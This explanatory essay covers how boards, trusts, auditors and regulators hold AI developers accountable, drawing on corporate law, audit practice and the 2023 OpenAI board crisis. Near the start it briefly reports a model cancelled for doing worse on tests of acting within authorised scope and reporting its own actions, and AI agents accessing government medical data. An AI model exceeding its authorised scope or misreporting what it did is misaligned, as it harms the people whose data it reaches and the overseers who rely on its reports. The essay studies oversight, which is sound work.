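# Independent oversight of AI developers: how trusts, boards and outside auditors divide accountability

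## Who could hold an AI developer to account, and what would that take?

Independent oversight of AI developers means that people outside a company's day-to-day management check how it builds, tests and releases advanced AI. Boards of directors, nonprofits that control companies, trusts that pick directors, advisory panels, outside auditors and government regulators all do this work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have the most elaborate arrangements. Google and Meta have tried others. These bodies differ greatly in how much they can learn about a company and whether they can make it stop what it is doing.

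The case for oversight starts with the fact that a developer tests its own model, judges whether the results are good enough, and then sells the model or holds it back. In September 2026, OpenAI released one model and cancelled another. Early in the month it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had paused a month earlier for triggering safety protocols, and warned that the model was skilled at breaching computer security (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Only a limited group of testers would get the strongest cyber tools (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). At the end of the month, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive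 Than Predecessor'*), the tests concerned authorised scope and the reporting of actions taken during a task.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the cancellation but objected to who had made the decision. A company loses customers when it holds a model back, and a rival under the same pressure may choose differently. Jackson also noted that OpenAI had apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people who had no part in it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise observed that users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear the risks of these systems but have little ability to examine or contest them.

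Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility to do this kind of work, and propose a profession of private auditors. These auditors would leave the release decision with the company, so choosing between the proposals partly means deciding how much power an overseer should have.

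### Accountability and three tests for it

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, forced resignations, ruinous publicity and vetoes over the actor's decisions.

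This narrow definition excludes many things that companies call accountability. Publishing information is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Consulting the public before a decision is participation, which does not include judging the decision afterwards. A developer that publishes a 200-page safety report has been transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question the report and impose consequences for a bad answer.

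Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but his scheme can also be applied to AI. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a three-part version in which the forum can request information from the agent, discuss it with the agent, and sanction the agent. Kun's agent is the AI system itself. In corporate oversight, the company that builds the system takes that role, and it has officers who can answer questions and money to lose.

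To apply the definition to a particular overseer, one can ask what it can see, decide and enforce. Seeing includes the power to ask for things management did not offer. Deciding means that the developer needs the overseer's consent for some choice, or that the overseer can reverse it. Enforcing concerns what happens when the developer ignores the overseer.

The test of decision slightly extends Bovens's scheme, in which accountability concerns past conduct and a power to direct conduct in advance counts as control. The extension is worth making for AI because questioning a chief executive afterwards does not undo an attack that somebody carried out with a released model.

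Few overseers pass all three tests, but some that fail one are still useful. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen and public audit offices, which can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament enforces them by putting pressure on the minister. An outside auditor of an AI company is in much the same position. Its findings matter if they reach a body that has power over the chief executive and is willing to act.

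Having legal power is different from being willing to use it, and neither guarantees that a decision will last. OpenAI's board passed the test of enforcement on paper, since it had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it on 17 November 2023. But four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

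### Directors, shares and public benefit corporations

Most of the oversight powers in this field are powers over a company's board. A share usually carries a claim on the company's value and a vote, which shareholders use to elect directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, which apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, the board manages the business or directs those who do. The board usually picks the chief executive and the other officers.

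Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove a director, with or without a reason, but they cannot dismiss a chief executive in the same way. In *Gorman v. Salamone*, as the law firm Hodgson Russ describes it, a Delaware court ruled that removing an officer is a substantive business decision, which shareholders may not make unless the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) allows it. Anyone who wants to control an AI company's management therefore needs to control the election of its directors.

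That control need not follow the money. A charter can divide the stock into share classes, each with its own voting and economic rights, and can give one class the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes:

- Class A, the stock on sale to the public, carries one vote per share and a normal economic claim.
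- Class N has the same economic claim and almost no votes. Its holders are mainly strategic business partners.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It carries no economic rights and elects a majority of the board, which Stokel-Walker puts at four directors of seven.
- Class F is a single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, and no economic rights.
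- Class E goes to employees other than the founders. It votes on a few limited matters and has no economic rights.

The trust that picks most of Anthropic's board has no claim on the company's value. An investor could hold a large part of that value and have no say over who runs the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are also public benefit corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, the directors of such a for-profit company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), a Delaware court has held that directors need not pursue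 the highest price for shareholders to the exclusion of everyone else's interests.

Public benefit status widens the range of interests directors may consider, but it provides little accountability because it adds nobody to check how they weigh those interests. The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, and it needs outside certification only if its own charter or bylaws require it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors must also consider the people affected by the company's conduct, but those people have no legal right to sue if directors neglect this duty.

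### Evaluations and audits

Testing a model is different from auditing a company, though public discussion often treats them as the same. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The two tests on which GPT-6.1 Astra did badly were evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's own safety assessment of a later model, also reports evaluations, which cover biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Either the developer or an outsider can run an evaluation, and the result describes how the model behaved under the conditions of the test.

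An audit is an independent check of a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues define an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. That information would include governance records, training processes and interviews with staff.

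A model can do well in a sound evaluation even if its developer manages other risks badly. Suppose a developer reports truthfully that its model refuses requests for help with hacking. That result doesn't show whether a thief could copy the model from the company's servers, or whether staff are using a stronger version internally with no refusals. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organisation by examining one component. Models that the company never releases can also cause harm, which a test of the public product will miss.

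Some audits justify more confidence than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Outsiders' access today usually depends on private contracts, and developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the public can read it.

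### The overseers and four kinds of independence

The table gives the usual position for each kind of overseer. Individual companies depart from it.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays for it | Typical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Shareholders, or the holders of one share class | The company; the board normally sets its own pay | Direct the business; choose and dismiss the chief executive |
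| Controlling nonprofit | Its own sitting board | Its own assets, which may include shares in the company | Appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Trust | Sitting trustees, after the company has chosen the first ones | The company supplies resources | Elect and remove some or most directors |
| Advisory panel | Usually the company | Usually the company | Recommend |
| Outside auditor | Usually the company, by contract | Usually the company | Deliver a conclusion |
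| Regulator | Government, under a statute | Taxpayers or industry fees | Demand information, fine, sue or forbid, as far as the statute allows |

Outsiders harmed by an AI developer are missing from the column of appointers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's scheme to machine learning, argues that being harmed by blameworthy action is almost always enough to earn someone a place in the forum, with power to demand explanations. None of these overseers gives injured outsiders such a place. The regulator comes closest, because it belongs to a government that voters can replace.

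Companies describe most of these bodies as independent, and the word covers at least four different things.

An overseer is financially independent if it does not make money when the company does. Anthropic's trustees hold no stake in the company. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, owns 26% of that company, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in those circumstances "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

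Independence of appointment depends on who picks the overseer, and Anthropic's trustees score lower on it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain that the company chose the first trustees and that sitting trustees choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. The three worked on the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, and they present the closeness between the trustees and the company as deliberate. Trustees who never spoke to the company would know too little about it to choose directors well, but the closeness also gives management a chance to influence the choice.

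Independent information may be the hardest kind of independence to get, and without it even an honest overseer may know no more than management does. Under the 2023 design, the trustees could request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company could withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidences or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Directors have far wider authority but still work largely from what officers and staff give them. Delaware law protects directors when they rely on such reports in good faith.

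Finally, an overseer that the company can dismiss, outvote or decline to rehire has a reason to go along with it. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and under the 2023 design a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the newer documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Auditors can feel similar pressure because they want to be rehired. Brundage and colleagues would limit that pressure with standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

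An overseer can be strong on one kind of independence and weak on another, so readers learn little from a claim that it is independent. Owning no shares is the easiest kind to announce, but it doesn't help a trustee who cannot get the developer's documents.

### The problem of many hands

Adding overseers may make up for the weakness of each, but it also makes responsibility harder to trace. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, in which a decision passes through so many people that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what, or whom to blame. Bovens pairs it with the problem of many eyes, where one organisation answers to several forums that apply different criteria. An AI developer faces both problems at once because its overseers take part in the decision, and each can assume that another is doing the checking.

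OpenAI's release procedure could let everyone involved deflect blame for a bad release. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release it. The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds, a power set out in a memorandum with California's attorney general. If a release went badly, the chief executive could point to the group's advice, the group could reply that it only advises, and the committee could say that the model had met the thresholds. It is even less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Stokel-Walker reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for such decisions to go to the board.

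In other industries, parties that share responsibility have blamed one another after a failure. After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, the public inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, accused the cladding makers, the refurbishment contractor and the local government of a "merry-go-round of buck-passing", as ABC News reported in *Survivors hope for answers as an inquiry delivers its report*. Survivors feared that the inquiry would spread the blame too widely.

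Overlapping oversight is useful when each overseer gathers its own evidence, because a second may catch what the first missed. If five overseers all read the same management summary, they provide roughly as much oversight as one, and each may feel safer because the other four are there.

Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to decide who should answer for an organisation's conduct. It can hold the organisation liable as a single body, or make the person at the top answer for everyone. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only special cases such as small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution, which Bovens considers the fairest approach. Judging individuals at an AI developer would take a record of who saw which test result, who objected and who approved the release, and outsiders rarely have one. Aprill said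 of judging how well a company is governed that "they're not required to make very much public."

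## What are a company's own directors and internal auditors answerable for?

In Delaware, shareholders with grounds to suspect wrongdoing can demand documents that other outsiders lack, such as board minutes. Whether a lawsuit against the directors can move forward often depends on those documents. Even then, directors answer for much less than the harm their company has done.

### Loyalty, care and the duty to monitor

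Directors owe the company and its shareholders two main duties. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves before making a decision. Under the duty of loyalty, they must act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Judges examine how the board reached a decision and generally don't rule on whether it was wise. If an AI developer's directors studied the test results, took advice and approved a release in good faith, a court would not hold them liable just because the release turned out badly.

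Disloyalty puts a director's own money at greater risk than carelessness does, because a Delaware company's charter can spare directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

*Caremark*, a 1996 case, concerned what directors owe when they never heard about the harm, which had long been unclear. Caremark, a healthcare company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients, and had paid more than $160 million to government bodies. Shareholders argued that the directors should have known what was going on. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must make a good-faith attempt to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can bring such problems to them. He also thought the claims against Caremark's own directors were extremely weak, and approved a settlement that brought some new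 compliance procedures but no money.

The Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). The case concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products had infected customers with the bacterium listeria. Three people died in the 2015 outbreak. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to accept an investment that diluted the existing shareholders.

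According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had plenty of warning. Inspectors had reported dripping condensation and other failings since 2009, and tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. None of these results appear in the board's minutes. The only sanitation news that reached the directors in 2014 was that a recent outside audit had gone well. They first discussed the contamination two days after the company began recalling products.

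Blue Bell's directors answered that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent regular government inspections, and that managers briefed them on operations. Strine replied that this described what managers did. The board itself had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it, although food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream. The court let the case go ahead but did not find the directors liable, since at that stage the judges had to read the complaint in the shareholder's favour.

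Few shareholders get even that far, because they must show bad faith, meaning that the board never tried to set up a reporting system or deliberately ignored the one it had. Even a poor system is usually enough to defeat the claim. Strine cites a case against the directors of General Motors, brought after customers had died. The court dismissed it because the company had a way of reporting risk to the board, and the shareholders were arguing only that it should have had a better one. Citigroup's directors also won a dismissal after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, because nobody disputed that it had procedures for monitoring risk.

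Shareholders also can't normally decide for themselves to sue, because the claim belongs to the company and its directors decide whether to bring it. A shareholder who wants to sue without the board's approval must give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the directors could decide impartially. In the Blue Bell case, the lower court counted seven compromised directors when the shareholder needed eight. The Supreme Court added an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. A board of real outsiders may oversee managers better, but it also makes it harder for shareholders to sue them.

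An AI developer's board would be exposed to a shareholder suit if it resembled Blue Bell's. For example, staff might have test results showing that a model could break into corporate networks, while the company had no rule requiring anyone to pass such results to the directors and the board's minutes never mentioned safety. If a release then cost the company heavily, shareholders could argue that the board had made no effort to learn about the risk most central to its business. Their case might still be weaker than the one against Blue Bell, because food law already required Blue Bell to control contamination, and the duty to monitor is strongest where a company may be breaking the law. Any damages would also go to the company, not to people the model had harmed.

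Directors can avoid most of this danger with little effort. A safety committee that met every quarter and received a report from management would probably defeat a *Caremark* claim, even if the report was poor.

### What public benefit status changes

Directors of a public benefit corporation have these same duties and must also balance shareholders' interests against other interests. Section 365 of the Delaware Code makes this balancing duty easy to satisfy. A director only has to make an informed and disinterested decision that at least some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest.

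The balancing duty is also weaker than the duty to monitor. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty. A charter clause can therefore exempt directors from damages for that failure, but not for a *Caremark* failure. At a company with such a clause, a director who neglected the public purpose would usually risk a court order at most, while one who made no attempt to set up safety reporting could owe damages.

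To sue under Section 367, plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth on the day they file. The two thresholds are equal when the company is worth $100 million. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, which few investors besides founders and the largest funds could hold, but $2 million worth would still be enough.

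Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At that price, a group of plaintiffs would have needed 22,495 shares to sue. A small fund could hold that many, and individuals could pool their shares. Only the 2% test applied while the company was private, so going public let far more shareholders sue.

The plaintiffs must also meet the ordinary rules for suits on a company's behalf, including the rule that they already held shares when the events they are suing over took place. An activist could not buy shares after a disastrous release in order to sue over it. Section 367 sets no threshold for a *Caremark* claim, and the holder of a single share can bring one.

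The affected public cannot bring a balancing suit. If an attacker used a developer's model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital could not sue on the ground that the directors had given its interests too little weight. It might sue the company on other grounds, such as negligence. This limit does not determine who can enforce Anthropic's separate trust agreement.

Investors get more information than other people, as well as more rights. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic's prospectus had little about the risks to everybody else.

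### Three lines of defence

A reporting system that satisfies a court can still give directors a false picture. Blue Bell's board heard about the good audit and none of the bad tests. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, thinks AI developers should borrow a remedy that is common in banking. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, divides the work of managing risk among three groups:

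- The first line consists of the people who build and sell the product. At a smaller AI lab these are the research leads and, above them, the executives in charge of research or products. They have to find risks, reduce them and tell the board what remains.
- The second line consists of risk, legal and compliance staff. They advise the first line and challenge its work.
- The third line is internal audit. Its staff take no part in running the business. They check the work of the other two lines and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

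Schuett argues that one executive should normally have final responsibility for AI risk, because sharing that responsibility among several weakens it. He also advises against using a company's technical safety or ethics team as its second line of defense, since those teams rarely see managing the company's risk as their job.

Internal auditors answer to the board for the soundness of their assessments, while managers remain responsible for the risk itself. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) contrasts the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large a risk is, with the head of internal audit, who tells it how far to trust that estimate.

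At an AI developer, internal auditors might ask why the company tests for some dangerous capabilities and skips others. They could sit in on meetings where researchers interpret results, since people who built a model and want to release it have reasons to play down bad news. They could also check whether staff follow the company's safety framework, its published rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework may call for a very expensive pause, and Schuett expects this would tempt the people involved to find the existing safeguards adequate. An engineer who thought a manager was ignoring a worrying result could go to the auditors, who could inform the board without making the matter public.

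There is little evidence that the full three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it works, and notes that it did not prevent past corporate scandals, though those companies may have applied it badly. Internal audit on its own has somewhat better support. A survey covering 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. That is a small study of perceptions, and Schuett warns that findings from other industries may not carry over to AI companies.

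Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence supposedly independent auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, so a developer would have to train auditors in AI, AI specialists in auditing, or some of each. Auditors also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the company's methods. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the developer, because a botched release is expensive.

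### Who has these arrangements in 2026

When Schuett revised his case for internal audit in 2024, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. His earlier article found that most big technology companies had internal audit teams, but that these teams often neglected AI's risks to society.

As of 2026, only some of what AI developers' directors and internal auditors do is publicly known. The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. Anthropic has described its board, supported by its trust and outside partners, as its third line. This does not fit the model well, because the third line is meant to be audit staff who have time to investigate and who report to the board, and directors who meet occasionally cannot do that work themselves.

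Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed companies, so they need audit committees, but those committees mainly oversee financial reporting. Any of the three could have auditors reviewing model risk without disclosing it. Schuett acknowledged the same uncertainty in 2024, since developers may keep such structures private or call them something else.

### A compulsory safety committee

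Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, would not let AI start-ups choose their own corporate structures. The two law professors studied OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and concluded that unusual structures were a poor way to protect safety. They cite the May 2024 resignations of the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, amid complaints that the company had neglected safety.

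Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require a safety committee on every AI start-up's board. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI labs and other companies. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and hold managers to the framework. Experts inside and outside the company would keep the committee informed about the risks.

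The proposal is modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies, but the comparison is looser than Fan and Nguyen suggest. The federal regulation they cite requires a company to disclose whether it has those committees. The duty to have them comes largely from other rules, including those of the stock exchanges, and these rules have exceptions. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts it from several requirements for independent directors.

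Fan and Nguyen consider the objection that a committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models, and reply that safety is important enough to justify the expense. But the proposal may have bigger problems than cost. Their committee could recommend a framework, but they do not give it the power to halt a release. Whoever elects the board would still choose its members. Fan and Nguyen suggest publishing a list of candidates on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, but an investors' trade group is an unlikely source of people independent of investors. A rule for start-ups would also not apply to Google or Meta.

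Finding qualified members would be hard because many people who know enough to challenge a lab's researchers have worked for a lab or might want to. Directors with other backgrounds can still be useful. Anthropic's trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the company's board, and Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is useful for asking whether a safety process is sound, but less so for judging whether a test that found no deception in a model could have detected it.

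Even three experts would work part-time and depend on the company's executives for information, and Schuett points out that executives may tell them what they want to hear. Members of OpenAI's board reportedly felt in 2023 that Altman had withheld important information from them, though Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome. A safety committee with its own audit staff could send someone to read the raw test results and interview the people who ran the tests, instead of having to ask the managers it was supposed to be checking.

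## Can directors with no financial stake overrule those who have one?

OpenAI's investors had no legal power to stop the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days the directors agreed to take him back. The episode remains the clearest test of whether directors with no financial stake in an AI company can overrule its investors.

### The structure in force in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing power, so it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors and give it to staff. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., kept control of them.

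Fan and Nguyen describe several terms meant to keep profit secondary to OpenAI's mission of building safe AI that benefits humanity. Directors owed their duty to that mission. Most had to be independent, and independent directors held no equity. OpenAI capped what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not cover such a system.

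The cap let investors earn up to 100 times what they put in. For Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, the limit would be $1.3 trillion, according to a Harvard Law Review chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). OpenAI would have had to become one of the world's largest companies before the cap reduced Microsoft's returns. Until then, Microsoft had the same reason as any other investor to want growth. It was also OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, but it had no vote on the board.

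The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a director at a Washington research centre on security and technology. Three other directors had left earlier that year. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove a director without notice or a formal meeting. The three outsiders therefore needed one insider's vote, and Sutskever joined them.

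### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were firing him. In a public statement they said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman and wanted him to stay on as president, but he resigned that day.

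By Saturday, news outlets were reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted both men back. Talks at OpenAI's offices on Sunday failed. The directors then replaced Murati, who had been trying to reinstate Altman, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company remained committed to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff began signing a letter to the board the same day. An early count found more than 500 signatures (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*), and by the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated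 Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

The signatories threatened to join Altman at Microsoft, which they said had assured them all of jobs. They wanted the whole board to resign and two new lead independent directors to take over, and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman and OpenAI director. They wrote that OpenAI's managers had already asked the directors to step down for the sake of stability, and that the directors had replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

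D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had every legal power they had held on Friday. With Altman and Brockman gone, they were three of the four remaining directors, and neither Microsoft nor the staff could vote them out. They held out until late on Tuesday, when OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The old directors got some concessions. D'Angelo stayed, neither Altman nor Brockman regained his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

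Employees had a lot of money at stake that week because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. The sale would value OpenAI at $80 billion or more, up from $29 billion in an earlier sale. After the dismissal, some outside investors began pulling out and considered marking their OpenAI holdings down to zero. The sale closed at $80 billion in February 2024, three months after Altman's return. Ignoring any dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were now worth about $2.8 million.

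### Why the directors acted

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". Stokel-Walker notes that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI never released a written report, so outsiders cannot check the evidence for the review's conclusions. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that people involved disagreed about how the new directors had learned of the findings.

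Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said he had also given directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, and that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots. Taylor and Summers publicly disputed the former directors' account.

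The Startup Fund is the easiest part of this for outsiders to check. Fan and Nguyen confirm that until 2024 Altman legally controlled the fund, which was separate from OpenAI and had $175 million in commitments. They also cite reporting that the arrangement was meant to be temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. Even if he did not profit from it, an independent board would want to know that its chief executive controlled a fund of that size.

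According to The New Yorker, the directors had also asked for evidence before they acted. Sutskever and others compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other documents, and alleged that Altman had misled managers and directors, particularly about safety. If that is right, the review separated trust from safety too sharply, since directors cannot oversee safety if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them about it.

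### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission in court

Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started the rival company xAI, tried to get a court to do what the directors had failed to do. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and Altman's removal from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

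Donors are poorly placed to bring such a case. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that under Delaware law, normally only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit. In May 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claim that the defendants had breached such duties, but let other parts of the suit continue.

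After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the remaining claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations. No court has ruled on the arguments by OpenAI's lawyers that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete.

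Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the deadline for suing is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, according to Fortune (2026). Even if he won the appeal, a new trial would be about what OpenAI owed its donors, not whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

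### Why the board lost

The staff could have beaten the board on their own, because the nonprofit would have controlled very little if the company had no employees. Noam Brown, a researcher who was one of the signatories, warned that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern."

Their reasons for signing are less clear. The share sale gave them a strong financial motive, but their letter was about the directors' competence and handling of the dismissal, and someone with no shares could have signed it for those reasons. Others may have signed out of fear, since Toner said many employees expected retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Because 97% of the staff signed, comparing them with those who didn't would reveal little about these motives.

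Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. An employee who resigned would normally have had to look for a job and might have given up valuable shares. Now Microsoft was offering jobs, and the shares might soon be worthless anyway. Microsoft could also provide the computing power to continue the work, which a smaller rival could not. In an interview earlier that year, Altman had said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. But Microsoft did not publicly threaten to do this, and Nadella promised to keep working with OpenAI. The job offers probably weakened the board more that week than OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's servers did.

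The directors also kept quiet about their reasons, which was their most easily avoided weakness. They lost the support of both people they chose to replace Altman. Murati campaigned for his return, and Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. If the directors did have 70 pages of evidence, they could have shown some of it to Murati, Shear or Microsoft before announcing anything.

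There is a good case that the structure was sound and the board simply used it badly. The directors had the authority they needed, and no court overturned their decision. Sutskever changed sides within three days, which suggests that the four had not prepared for opposition. A board that had found a willing successor and explained its decision might have succeeded.

Even a well-explained dismissal would have put the share sale at risk, and the staff could still have left. The directors had the formal power to replace the chief executive without anyone's agreement, but the structure gave them no practical way to do it without the consent of the staff, and perhaps of Microsoft too. Better preparation might have won them that consent.

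### The case that the board did too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that mission-minded directors may do too much, because they answer to nobody and bear none of the losses when they are wrong. Critics usually worry that such directors will give in to investors, and Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen too.

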